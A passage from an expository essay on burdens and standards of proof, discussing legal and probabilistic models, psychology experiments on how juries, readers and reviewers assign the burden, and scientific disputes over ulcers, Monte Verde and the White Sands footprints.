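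Kaplow thinks the simple formula works better for decisions about the future, such as whether to license a drug, where deterrence is not the authority's main concern. Even there, an agency has to consider the size of the benefits and harms as well as their likelihood. The US Environmental Protection Agency's decision about the solvent PCE was of this kind.

The main objection to Kaplow's approach is that nobody has the information it requires. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, point out that a person strolling across a field, a couple parking in a secluded spot and a company dumping toxic waste are all trespassing, but their acts have very different harms and benefits. Officials would need a separate threshold for each kind of act, and would have to keep revising the thresholds as people changed their behaviour to exploit them. Kaplow concedes that this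 information is not readily available. But he argues that applying the ordinary civil standard properly would require much the same information, since the probability that a suspicious act was harmful depends on how often people commit harmful and harmless acts of that kind.

Kaplow also assumes that people care only about their average gain or loss, not about risk. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, find that if people dislike risk, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do. People who may go to prison even if they obey the law have less reason to obey it. Even courts that care only about deterrence therefore have a reason to require strong evidence in criminal cases. So Kaplow has shown that a standard of proof has effects that the simple formula leaves out, but he has not shown, or claimed to show, that the present standards are too high or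 too low.

### Comparing stories

A fixed threshold also gives an odd result when a claim has more than one element, which evidence scholars call the conjunction problem. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, imagines a woman who sues a driver after a crash. She must prove that he was speeding and that the crash caused her neck injury. Suppose each element is 60% probable and the two are independent. She has proved each on the balance of probabilities, but the probability that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. To reach 0.5 for the whole claim, she would have to prove each element to about 0.71. With three independent elements at 0.6, the probability of the whole claim would be about 0.22.

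Cheng's solution is to give up the threshold of 0.5 and have the jury compare her story with each of the alternatives:

| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| He was speeding and the crash caused the injury | 0.36 |
| He was speeding but she already had the injury | 0.24 |
| He was not speeding but the crash caused the injury | 0.24 |
| He was not speeding and she already had the injury | 0.16 |

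Her story is more probable than any of the others, so she wins. But the driver is not liable in any of the other three, whose combined probability is 0.64. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to the philosopher Rafal Urbaniak. Courts that followed Cheng's rule in 100 such cases would expect to make the wrong award in 64. Cheng replies that the jury's legal task is to settle on a single account of what happened, so the driver may not add together the probabilities of his alternatives. He admits that his rule is almost certainly not the best one for maximising social welfare.

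A court could instead keep the threshold of 0.5 and apply it to the claim as a whole. The woman would then lose, and claims with more parts would be harder to prove, but that seems less strange than an award that is probably a mistake. The problem is also smaller in practice than in the example, because the parts of a claim are often connected. Evidence that the driver was going very fast also makes it more likely that the crash injured her.

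If jurors decide a case by comparing the two sides' stories, a defendant might have to offer one. Legal rules let a defendant stay silent and win because the plaintiff's evidence is weak, and Schachtman Law's *Reinventing the Burden of Proof* objects that a comparison leaves no room for this. Cheng answers that if the defendant offers no story, the jurors will supply the best one they can think of. How well this protects a silent defendant depends on what the jurors come up with.

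Cheng also wants civil courts to start from even odds, out of fairness to both sides, and to ask only how well each story predicts the evidence. This would explain why courts usually reject claims that rest on statistics alone. Suppose a blue bus forces a driver off the road, and her only evidence of whose it was is that one company runs 80% of the blue buses in town. The company's share would be about the same whether or not its bus was involved, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and she loses.

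The drawback of Cheng's rule is that courts ignore prior probabilities even when they matter. In a well-known puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run was blue. This evidence is four times as probable if the cab was blue as if it was green, so the blue company loses under Cheng's rule. But the prior odds that the cab was blue were 15 to 85. Multiplying them by 4 gives odds of 60 to 85, which is a probability of about 41%.

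### Moving the burden when the arguments are tied

Some researchers model burdens of proof with logic instead of probabilities. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor proposed that when a party has the burden of persuasion on a claim, its argument fails unless that argument is strictly stronger than those against the claim. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) adds that every step leading to the claim must hold up too. For example, a prosecutor who relies on a witness to show that a killing was not in self-defence has not met the burden if the witness's reliability is in doubt, even if nobody has contradicted the testimony.

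One method evaluates arguments in two stages. The first marks each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, ignoring the burden of proof. The second uses the burden to settle the undecided arguments.

In one example, a patient harmed during treatment sues the doctor. The doctor is liable unless she was not negligent, and she was not negligent if she followed the medical guidelines. The evidence that she followed them is as good as the evidence that she did not. The first stage establishes the harm but leaves everything else undecided. Under Italian law, as Calegari and Sartor describe it, the doctor must prove that she was not negligent. Her argument is no stronger than the patient's, so the second stage rejects it. Nothing then prevents the inference from harm to liability, and she loses. If the law instead required the patient to prove negligence, under the same definitions the second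 stage would reject the patient's argument and accept the doctor's, and she would win.

| Conclusion | Before applying a burden | Burden on the doctor | Burden on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed the guidelines | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| The doctor was negligent | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |
| The doctor is liable | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |

The first row shows that a court can decide the case while remaining unsure what the doctor did. Calegari and Sartor also offer a version in which the court works backwards from its conclusion. If it holds that she was negligent because she failed to prove otherwise, it must also hold that she did not follow the guidelines. That is closer to Lord Hoffmann's view that a court must treat every disputed fact as a 0 or a 1. The first version seems safer if anyone else will rely on the court's findings. A hospital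 reviewing its procedures, for example, would want to know that the evidence about the guidelines was evenly balanced.

The model has no standards of proof, so it does not specify how strong an argument must be, though according to the paper such standards could be added. It therefore complements the cost formula, which gives a standard but needs a separate rule for an exact tie.

### Whether scientists should count the costs of error

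The threshold formula seems to suit courts and regulators, who have to act. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that it applies to scientists too. His paper, "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments", starts from the fact that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner thought that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. If wrongly accepting that the drug is safe would be 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the formula gives a threshold of 99.9%. A threshold not far above 50% might be enough for the buckles.

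Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that people use the same hypothesis for many purposes, and that being wrong about it is worse for some purposes than for others. Wrongly judging a batch of polio vaccine to be free of live virus is much worse if doctors give it to children than if vets give it to animals. A scientist who accepted that the batch was safe would be choosing the same threshold of proof for both uses.

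Jeffrey's proposal would suit the dispute over PCE. Suppose scientists reported a 30% probability that the solvent causes liver disease in people. A regulator who thought missing a real hazard was four times as bad as banning a harmless chemical would ban PCE, because the threshold for a ban would be 20%. A jury with the same evidence could not find that PCE had more likely than not caused one worker's illness. The scientists would not have to decide for either of them which mistake was worse.

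Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being 30% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. That answer works for an ideal reasoner, but a real scientist has to calculate the 30% from data, and the calculation depends on many earlier decisions.

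The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 by looking at those earlier decisions. Her best example is a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and looked for liver tumours. Other pathologists examined the same slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and the three tumour counts differed. Some slides were borderline. Counting borderline slides as cancer produces more false positives, and counting them as harmless produces more false negatives. Anyone who later uses the counts to calculate the probability that dioxin causes cancer is relying on that choice.

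In principle, the pathologist could attach a probability to every slide, but scientists make too many such choices to report them all this way, and most readers could not use the result. In her later work, Douglas also argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not serve as evidence themselves. A pathologist may diagnose cancer on less evidence because missing a carcinogen would be terrible, but not because she wants the government to ban dioxin. An outsider who sees only the tumour count, however, cannot tell which motive she had.

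Douglas is right that scientists cannot avoid such choices, but Jeffrey's advice still helps with those they can postpone. If scientists publish the slides, someone who weighs the two mistakes differently can make a new count from them, as happened with the dioxin study.

### Where the numbers come from

All the probabilistic models need someone to specify how bad each kind of error is, and few people have tried to derive those values. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, estimates how bad a wrongful conviction is from the length of the sentence. For illustration, he counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity. A 30-year sentence for murder then makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which gives a threshold of 0.91. For theft, with the Dutch maximum of four years and a fine, the threshold is only about 0.57.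 Few judges would convict someone of theft on evidence that would barely win a civil case. Günther calls the figures a proof of concept and leaves the right measure of severity to future research.

He also assumes that a court should consider only whether the defendant gets the punishment he deserves. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, whom Kaplow quotes, also wanted to count the crimes a guilty defendant might commit after an acquittal, and those others might commit after seeing him go free. Counting these crimes makes a wrongful acquittal worse and so lowers the threshold for conviction. The formula works with either man's view of how bad a wrongful acquittal is, so it cannot show which view is right.

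The prior probability causes a similar problem. Suppose two judges use a threshold of 0.91 and hear evidence that is 60 times as probable if the accused is guilty as if the accused is innocent. A judge who starts with a 20% probability of guilt ends at 94% and convicts, while one who starts at 10% ends at 87% and acquits. Günther would remove the disagreement by setting the prior at 1 minus the threshold, which he offers as an interpretation of the presumption of innocence. With a threshold of 10/11, every judge would start at 1/11 and would need evidence 100 times as probable if the accused is guilty. This makes the verdict less arbitrary, but it counts the harm of a wrongful conviction twice, once in the threshold and again in the prior.

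Even if everyone agreed on the prior and on how bad each kind of error is, a jury might not apply the resulting standard. American courts have generally refused to put a number on reasonable doubt, so jurors have to decide what the phrase means without a figure such as 0.91, and no model can calculate what they will do.

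## Experiments on how people assign and apply a burden of proof

Researchers can use models to recommend a standard of proof, but they need experiments to test how people apply it. They usually keep the evidence the same and change one other thing, such as who speaks first in an argument, how a judge words the instructions, or what a scientific manuscript concludes. If people's judgements then differ by more than chance would explain, that change has affected how much proof they want.

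### Whoever starts the argument

The psychologists Jeremy Bailenson and Lance Rips had people read short disputes and choose the speaker with the greater burden of proof. They reported in *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (1996) that readers put more of the burden on whoever made the first claim. Readers sometimes put less of it on a speaker who ended with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?", although a challenge is not evidence.

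To rule out weaker arguments by the first speakers as the explanation, Bailenson and Rips (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, wrote nine disputes in two versions each. In one version of the abortion dispute, Ted begins by saying that abortion should be legal and Ron disagrees. In the other, Ron begins, but each man makes the same three claims. Forty-eight people read one version of each dispute and circled the name of the speaker who had "more to do" to prove himself correct. They chose the first speaker 58% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if order made no difference.

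*Claim Strength and Burden of Proof in Interactive Arguments* (Bailenson, 1997) gives more detail on what seems to be the same experiment. The readers were psychology students. In a pretest, other students had rated each claim separately, and Bailenson replaced some claims until the two sides were about equally convincing, with an average gap of 0.16 on a seven-point scale. The second speaker also had the last word, which might have been an advantage, but Bailenson says that in the 1996 experiments the first speaker had the heavier burden even when he spoke last.

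Opening claims also became less convincing when an argument followed them. They scored 3.09 out of 7 when people read them in a shuffled list and 2.67 when they were part of a dispute. They scored 2.50 when a single speaker made the opening claim and supported it with two more statements. Bailenson and Rips think readers questioned the claim because of the rest of the argument, when they might otherwise have let it pass.

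Another possible reason is that people distrust a speaker who gives more reasons than a claim seems to need. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh built a model of this reaction and tested it in a 2026 study. In their model, listeners may infer that the speaker expected disagreement and become suspicious. A simple Bayesian model, by contrast, predicts that supporting evidence will always make a claim more credible. Archbishop Whately had already warned debaters against volunteering weak arguments.

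The students in these experiments said which speaker had more work left to do, not which should lose if both stopped talking, so they were not quite judging a burden of proof in the strict sense. A student could think that Ted had more to do and still call the argument a draw.

In an experiment described in *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002), seventy Dutch school students aged 17 and 18 rated how reasonable it was for someone to refuse to defend a view. In one dialogue, Eric wants to raise the speed limit from 120 to 150 kilometres an hour and Peter wants to keep it at 120. Eric asks why, and Peter answers that Eric should explain why it ought to be 150. The students rated refusals like Peter's as unreasonable, but they were more lenient when the person refusing was defending the status quo or a common belief than when neither side had that advantage, as in a dispute over whether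 a politician was fit for parliament.

The students made an exception for people accused of something they could hardly disprove. When Anita told Robert to prove that he had not cheated on her, the students found his refusal about as reasonable as the ordinary replies in the experiment, which averaged almost 5.7 out of 7. Their views therefore combine several of the philosophers' rules. They expected both sides to defend their claims, but gave some credit to the accepted view and more to a person facing an impossible demand for proof. The researchers avoided revealing who had spoken first wherever they could, because they suspected that readers would expect that person to give reasons first. Bailenson and Rips's results suggest that this precaution was sensible.

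### Whether the burden adds anything to the evidence

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubt that the legal idea of a burden of proof belongs in everyday argument. In 2007 they called applying it there a "hasty transference", according to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*. Unlike a court, two people discussing whether a drug has side effects may only want to become more or less confident, in which case it may not matter whether their confidence passes a particular level.

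An experiment that Oaksford and Hahn published in 2004 fits this view. They had people rate short arguments about a drug's side effects. People found an argument more convincing when it rested on 50 experiments rather than one, and when it agreed with what the listener in the dialogue already believed. Bayes' rule predicts both results without any assumption about who has the burden of proof.

The dispute between Ted and Ron is harder to explain in this way, because both versions contained the same claims. *Reasoning Dialogues*, a review of such experiments, concludes that both the structure and the content of a conversation affect the burden. A Bayesian could reply that the structure is itself evidence. People seldom start an argument to defend something that everyone accepts, so readers may guess that the first speaker has the less plausible view. Bailenson and Rips prefer the explanation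 that the first speaker sets the terms of the argument and the second only has to respond. Researchers could test these explanations by telling readers that a coin toss had decided who spoke first. If the effect disappeared, the Bayesian would probably be right.

### Telling jurors how sure to be

In 1979 Chief Justice Burger noted a lack of studies on whether jurors understand the differences between the three standards of proof. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton published one in 1985. They asked mock jurors to decide civil cases under one of the three standards, which they defined either in the usual legal language or as a percentage (51% for a preponderance of the evidence, 71% for clear and convincing evidence and 91% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt). Among jurors given percentages, fewer found for the plaintiff as the standard rose, but the standard made no reliable difference among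 those given the legal definitions.

Kagehiro reached the same conclusion in a 1990 review of this research, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*. Definitions that combined the legal wording with a number had not worked in 1985, but they did in the research she reviewed.

The wording of the legal definitions may have had a small effect that the experiments missed. But the numbers had a visible effect on the same kind of juror, so the legal wording was at best much less effective.

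One reason may be that people disagree about what the words mean. When researchers ask judges and mock jurors to put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", some choose 90% or more and others choose much less. *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, which reports a survey of American trial judges, argues that a standard should mean the same thing to everyone in every courtroom. Researchers at Vanderbilt University say it is unclear how laypeople interpret either the civil or the criminal standard, and are comparing both with people's own sense of how much evidence is enough.

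A numerical standard also has a weakness, since jurors can only apply a threshold of 91% if they can judge how probable guilt is. In their 2013 experiments with mock jurors, Andreas Glöckner and Christoph Engel drew on a theory that people decide difficult cases by making the evidence fit together. As jurors begin to favour one verdict, they start to see ambiguous evidence as supporting it. On this theory, a juror who was 75% sure of guilt could become more than 91% sure without hearing anything new, and the stricter standard would protect the accused less than the court intended.

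### A civil standard above one half

The civil standard of proof requires only a probability above 50%. In *Loss aversion, omission bias, and the burden of proof in civil litigation*, Zamir and Ritov (2012) ran experiments on how people apply this standard and concluded that they most likely require more than 51%. A plausible reason is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. A judge may therefore see wrongly ordering a defendant to pay as worse than wrongly dismissing a claim, which leaves the money where it was.

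Zamir and Ritov also offer an argument for a higher standard. Most people mind losing $10,000 more than failing to gain it, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. A defendant who wrongly has to pay suffers a loss, while a plaintiff who wrongly gets nothing misses a gain. If the loss is twice as bad, the formula that sets the threshold from the harm of each kind of error gives 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or about 67%. Zamir and Ritov say that other considerations count against raising the standard. Their argument also depends on what each side regards as its starting point. A worker who sues over medical bills he has already paid may well feel that he is trying to recover a loss.

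A Swiss judge in an ordinary civil case is supposed to be convinced that the plaintiff's allegations are true, which sounds much stricter than "more likely than not". But in an experiment with members of Swiss courts and of the general public, participants who were 63% convinced of a claim had a 50% chance of granting it. The two groups did not differ noticeably, and people who were more averse to losses had to be more convinced before they would grant a claim.

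By the cost formula, a threshold of 63% means treating a wrong award as about 1.7 times as bad as a wrong dismissal. Yet the threshold that would minimise the harm from mistakes, calculated from the participants' own answers, was no different from the common-law standard. People may therefore demand more proof than their own view of the two mistakes would justify. The experiments suggest that people apply the common-law standard more strictly than it is written and the Swiss standard less strictly. The two standards may therefore be closer in practice than on paper, but confirming this would require giving both groups the same cases.

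### Reviewers and unwelcome results

Journal reviewers decide whether a scientific claim has enough support to publish. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney tested whether they ask for more support when they dislike the conclusion. He sent 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal an invented manuscript about whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it. Every copy described the same procedure, but the results supported the behaviourist view in some copies, contradicted it in others, and were mixed or missing in the rest.

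Reviewers who got the welcome results rated the methods 4.2 on average, on a scale that went up to 6. Those who got the unwelcome results rated the same methods 2.4. Mahoney had also accidentally left a mistake in the manuscript. About 71% of the reviewers with unwelcome results noticed it, compared with 25% of those with welcome ones. The groups were small, and reviewers who read the same version often disagreed with one another, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

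In 2000 Karl-Ludwig Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow reported a larger experiment with 398 reviewers, who did not know they were taking part. Each received a short report on a treatment for obesity, identical except that the treatment was orthodox in one version and unconventional in the other. The odds that a reviewer rated the report as important were about three times as high for the orthodox version, but the 95% confidence interval, 1.03 to 8.25, only just excludes 1. Only 141 reviewers returned usable forms, and those who reviewed the unconventional report may have differed from those who discarded it. Rating a report as important is also not quite the same as finding it convincing, since a reviewer could be convinced by the report and still consider the treatment a curiosity.

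Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues found in 2010 that reviewers can also be biased against papers that report no effect. They sent 238 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two nearly identical versions of an invented paper comparing ways of giving antibiotics around surgery. One version reported a difference between the treatments, and the other reported none. About 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the version that reported a difference, compared with 80% for the other. The researchers had planted errors in both, and reviewers found about twice as many in the version that reported no difference.

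These reviewers were harder on the paper that did not claim an effect, even though a significance test places the burden of proof on the claim that there is one. If reviewers in other fields do the same, an effect is harder to establish but easier to publish. This preference would help explain why journals contain so few non-significant results.

Some of this unequal treatment is defensible. Reviewers have reason to suspect the methods behind an astonishing result, as physicists did with OPERA's neutrinos. They might also have had reason to suspect the study of the unconventional obesity treatment, if earlier research made the treatment implausible. But this does not justify overlooking a mistake in a paper whose conclusion they welcome. The mistake is just as damaging, and fewer people will look for it after publication.

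### From the experiment to the courtroom and the journal

Readers, jurors and reviewers all favoured one side when the evidence was equal, and most of them favoured the side resisting a change. The Dutch students were more lenient towards defenders of the status quo, people deciding civil claims seem to lean towards the defendant, and reviewers preferred the orthodox treatment. The advantage of speaking second may be another example, if readers assume that the person who starts an argument wants to change something. Emerson's reviewers do not fit the pattern, because they marked down the paper that left the existing view of the two treatments unchanged. A general preference for the status quo therefore explains at most part of the results.

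Kagehiro and Stanton's jurors could follow a threshold when they got it as a number, but the readers and reviewers received no threshold. Their judgements therefore show their habits, but not whether clear instructions would change those habits. An editor could test this by telling some reviewers to judge the methods before they saw the results.

Mock trials leave out features of real trials that could affect verdicts. A participant who reads a few pages and knows that no one will actually be convicted has less reason to worry about a mistake than a juror who has watched the defendant for a week. Many mock jurors also decide alone, although real jurors have to persuade one another. An experiment by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), came closer to a real trial. Jurors gave their own verdicts on a recorded case, and groups then gave theirs after deliberating.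 The researchers asked for each decision both as a verdict and as a probability, which shows how sure people were when they voted to convict.

Experiments that use invented manuscripts don't capture what happens after the first review. An editor may overrule a hostile reviewer, the author may answer the objections, or a second journal may accept what the first rejected. Such experiments therefore can't distinguish a bias that delays an author by six months from a more serious one that suppresses a correct result for decades.

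Even a perfect experiment would not settle who ought to carry the burden of proof. Dare and Kingsbury make this point about a 2001 paper in which Bailenson again reported that people give the burden to whoever starts an argument. They think people often assign burdens wrongly, so a habit is not justified just because it is common. Similarly, omission bias may explain why a civil standard of proof above 50% feels right, but it is not a reason to adopt one.

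The experiments are more useful once someone has decided what the burden should be. If a legislature wants plaintiffs and defendants to share the risk of error equally, but jurors require a 65% probability before finding for the plaintiff, the law is not having its intended effect. Giving jurors the required probability as a number is the remedy with the best experimental support, but a court would first need to know whether jurors still apply that number after hearing live witnesses and deliberating with eleven others.

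## Scientific disputes in which newcomers had to prove their case

Real disputes go on for years, and in some it eventually becomes clear who was right, whereas an experiment with an invented manuscript ends when the reviewers return their forms.

### Ulcers and antibiotics

In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum just below it. They prescribed bland diets, antacids and, later, drugs that reduce acid production. In 1983 Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, and Robin Warren, a pathologist at the same hospital in Perth, Australia, began to report a link between ulcers and a spiral bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Their first full study covered 100 patients, and all 13 who had a duodenal ulcer also had the bacterium.

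Marshall submitted a report of this work to the Australian Gastroenterology Society's 1983 meeting. According to Dare and Kingsbury, it was one of only eight submissions, out of 67, that the society rejected. But *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published letters from both men that year and their full study in 1984.

The study left room for doubt, because the bacteria might have moved into stomachs that were already diseased, and most people who carry them never get an ulcer. To show that the bacteria could make a healthy stomach ill, Marshall drank a culture of them in 1984. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but no ulcer.

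In 1988 Marshall, Warren and colleagues published a trial with 100 infected ulcer patients. Each got either an acid-reducing drug or a bismuth compound, together with an antibiotic or a placebo. After healing, ulcers came back within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who had lost them. Dare and Kingsbury think this clearly demonstrated the role of the bacterium. That is a little too strong, because the researchers could randomize only the drugs, and the patients who lost the bacteria may have differed in other ways.

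An Austrian trial published in 1993 avoided that problem. Every patient got the same acid-reducing drug, and half of them, chosen at random, also got antibiotics. Ulcers returned within a year in 8% of the patients who got antibiotics and 86% of those who did not. In 1994, 11 years after the first reports and six years after the 1988 trial, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

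Dare and Kingsbury think that unequal burdens of proof rarely help people find the truth, and they say that doctors put too heavy a burden on the bacterial theory of ulcers. But they also quote a 2004 reply in which Kimball Atwood wrote that caution had been reasonable. By the 1980s, acid-reducing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks, with few side effects. The first antibiotic that doctors widely used against the bacterium had definite side effects, some much like ulcer symptoms. Dare and Kingsbury concede that if Atwood is right, doctors may have been entitled to ask for more evidence.

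Atwood's 95% is a figure for healing, but the trials found the big difference in relapse. A patient whose ulcer heals in June and returns in December still has the disease. His argument is also about what doctors should prescribe, not what causes ulcers. Side effects are a good reason to demand strong evidence before giving antibiotics to millions of people, but not to reject a conference talk.

It is hard to tell how much of the 11 years was due to undue resistance. Researchers also needed time to run trials that followed patients for a year and to find drugs that reliably killed the bacteria. The best combination in the 1988 trial cleared the bacteria from only 70% of patients.

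### What a site older than Clovis had to prove

In the 1930s, archaeologists working near Clovis, New Mexico, found distinctive stone spear points among mammoth bones. For decades, most North American archaeologists believed that the people who made such points, about 13,000 years ago, were the first in the Americas. On this view, their ancestors had crossed from Asia to Alaska and then walked south through a corridor between two melting ice sheets. Anyone who claimed to have found an older site had to prove its age.

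In a 1969 article in *Science*, the geologist and archaeologist Vance Haynes set out three requirements for such a proof. There had to be a human skeleton or artefacts that were clearly human work, they had to lie in undisturbed deposits where people had left them, and their minimum age had to come from fossils of known age or from material that a laboratory could date reliably. Each requirement guards against a common mistake. Rivers can chip stones so that they look like tools, floods and burrowing animals can move objects from one layer to another, and an ancient log can end up in a recent campfire. If a site has an independent 80% chance of meeting each requirement, it has only a 51% chance of meeting all three.

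Many sites claimed to be older than Clovis failed scrutiny. At Calico, in California, the famous fossil hunter Louis Leakey backed a claim that people had made stone tools long before Clovis, but Haynes argued that natural processes had probably chipped the stones.

Monte Verde, beside a creek in southern Chile, was a more serious candidate. Tom Dillehay began excavating it in 1977. Wet peat had preserved things that normally rot, including wooden stakes, pieces of hide and meat, chewed seaweed and the remains of hut-like structures. The site also had a human footprint next to a hearth. Radiocarbon dating put the occupation at about 14,500 years ago, some 1,500 years before Clovis.

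Acceptance took about two decades. In 1997 David Meltzer of Southern Methodist University led a group of archaeologists, including some sceptics, to Chile. They found no reason to question the dating, and Monte Verde went into the textbooks, according to Live Science's *Monte Verde, one of the earliest Indigenous sites in South America*. Haynes was one of the visitors. Logging and floods had by then destroyed the area where people had lived, so the group relied on the finds, the excavation records and what was left of the surrounding deposits. They inspected Dillehay's evidence but did not excavate independently, which became important later.

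The archaeologist David Kilby said in Gizmodo's *That 'Oldest Site in the Americas' Claim Just Took a Massive Hit* that a wait of years was to be expected for an extraordinary claim. The Debrief's *Controversial Study Challenges Age of Famous Monte Verde Site* reports that Dillehay never let his doctoral students work on Monte Verde because he thought it would destroy their careers. He also said that he had met no doubts from Europeans and few from South Americans, while North American supporters of the Clovis-first view "just gave us hell". If his memory is accurate, archaeologists demanded more of the same evidence in North America, where they had built their careers on Clovis.

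Not everyone accepted the site after 1997. Stuart Fiedel, an American archaeologist, criticised it in 1999 and again in 2022, and its defenders answered him in *Correcting Fiedel Once Again*. Ben Potter of the University of Alaska Fairbanks told The Debrief that in a 2012 survey of archaeologists, 67% accepted the early date and 33% rejected it or would not commit.

### Footprints at White Sands

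In 2021 researchers reported finding still older traces of people in North America, human footprints in an ancient lake bed at White Sands National Park in New Mexico. The footprints lay between layers of seeds that they dated as 21,000 to 23,000 years old. The footprints easily met two of Haynes's requirements, because nobody could mistake them for natural marks and a flood cannot carry a footprint to another layer.

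Only the dates were still in dispute. The seeds came from ditch grass, which grows under water and can take in old carbon dissolved from rock, so they might have looked thousands of years older than they were. Critics asked for dates from other material. In 2023 the team supplied them, using pollen from conifers, which take their carbon from the air, and luminescence dating, which estimates when buried grains of sand were last exposed to sunlight. Both methods supported the original age. A 2025 study of ancient mud that used other laboratories also supported it, though its lead author, Vance Holliday, had also worked on the 2021 paper.

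The critics had named one specific fault that could have produced the result, so the team knew which test to run and answered them within two years. The footprints' age is still disputed because they are much older than other sites in the Americas, according to Live Science's *Ancient Indigenous people in New Mexico lived through extreme climate change* (2026). This objection is harder to answer because only the discovery of other sites of similar age, not further tests at White Sands, could remove it.

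Genetic evidence does not quite settle the question either. Live Science's *The ancestors of today's Indigenous people arrived in the Americas* reports on a review, published in September 2026, which found that the ancestors of today's Indigenous peoples arrived no earlier than about 21,000 years ago. The review does not rule out earlier arrivals by other people. The oldest footprints might therefore have been left by a group with no living descendants, or their dates might be somewhat too old.

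### An ash layer and a disputed creek

The burden of proof over Monte Verde shifted in March 2026, when Surovell, Méndez and colleagues argued in *A mid-Holocene age for Monte Verde challenges the timeline of human colonization* (2026) that people had lived there between 8,200 and 4,200 years ago. They called their work the first independent investigation of the site in nearly 50 years. Todd Surovell, of the University of Wyoming, had long considered the site anomalous. In Cowboy State Daily's *U.W. Archaeologist Shakes Scientific World With New Evidence Of Human Arrival* (2026), he described it as "a statistical outlier in terms of age, location, and human behavior".

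Surovell's team argues that a volcano covered the area in ash, called the Lepué Tephra, about 11,000 years ago. In their account, the creek then cut down through the ash and the Ice Age sediments below it, leaving parts of the old valley floor above it as terraces. It washed out old wood and bones and dropped them on the new, lower ground, where people camped thousands of years later. The site would therefore be younger than the ash despite being lower, and the old radiocarbon dates would be correct for the wood but not for the camp. Surovell calls this "an old wood problem" in Larson (2026), *When did humans arrive in the Americas?*.

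Several archaeologists not involved in the work found this convincing. Kilby told Gizmodo that the argument rests on basic principles of geology and that volcanic ash is among the most reliable markers for dating layers.

Others did not, and in May 2026 *Science* published three replies online. Waters, Halligan and colleagues (2026), in *Geoarchaeological Assessment of the Suggested Middle Holocene Age for Monte Verde II*, used Surovell's data to argue that the creek had cut down much earlier. Surovell's team had found the ash on an intermediate terrace as well as on the highest one. The intermediate terrace must have existed before ash could settle on it, so if the ash is 11,000 years old, the creek had already begun cutting by then. Surovell's team had also obtained luminescence dates of about 18,100 and 14,300 years for stream sand at the base of the low terrace. If the creek was laying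 down sand there at those dates, there was low ground for people to camp on 14,500 years ago.

Waters and colleagues add that the ash is probably not the Lepué Tephra, citing an evaluation of its chemistry by Dillehay's team. This conflicts with their point about the intermediate terrace, which requires the ash to be 11,000 years old. Either point would weaken Surovell's case. If the ash is the Lepué, some of the cutting happened too early for his account, and if it is not, he can no longer use it as a marker. But the two points cannot both be right, so they should not count as separate evidence against him. The sand dates do not depend on the ash and are probably the harder problem for him. Surovell's team might answer that the sand belongs to an older deposit that the creek later exposed, but they would have to show this.

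The critics also question whether water moved the finds. Excavators at Monte Verde recovered more than 400 animal bones, from at least seven gomphotheres (extinct relatives of the elephant) and from other animals. Surovell's team found old wood in the high terrace but reported no bones there. Dillehay's team adds in *Geomorphological and Archaeological Evidence at Monte Verde II* that the finds lay in a layer two to three centimetres thick and that the bones have none of the wear a stream would cause.

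Their best evidence is the chewed seaweed, which they date to between 14,200 and 14,300 years ago. It is so fragile that a flood would probably have torn it apart. Monte Verde is also about 58 km from the Pacific (Dunham, 2026, *Researchers defend older age of key archaeological site in Chile*), so somebody presumably carried the seaweed there. Surovell told The Debrief that none of the dated material is clearly human work, and that later people could have picked up Ice Age wood and bone and shaped it. That could explain a wooden stake or a carved tusk, but not why anyone would chew seaweed that was already 6,000 years old. Surovell therefore has to deny either that people chewed it or that the dates are right.

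The Dillehay team also argues, less convincingly, that Surovell matched up the wrong layers, because his dates are out of order, with a layer dated to about 7,200 years ago lying above one dated to about 5,000 years ago. But one would also expect dates in the wrong order if a creek had been washing old wood into younger mud.

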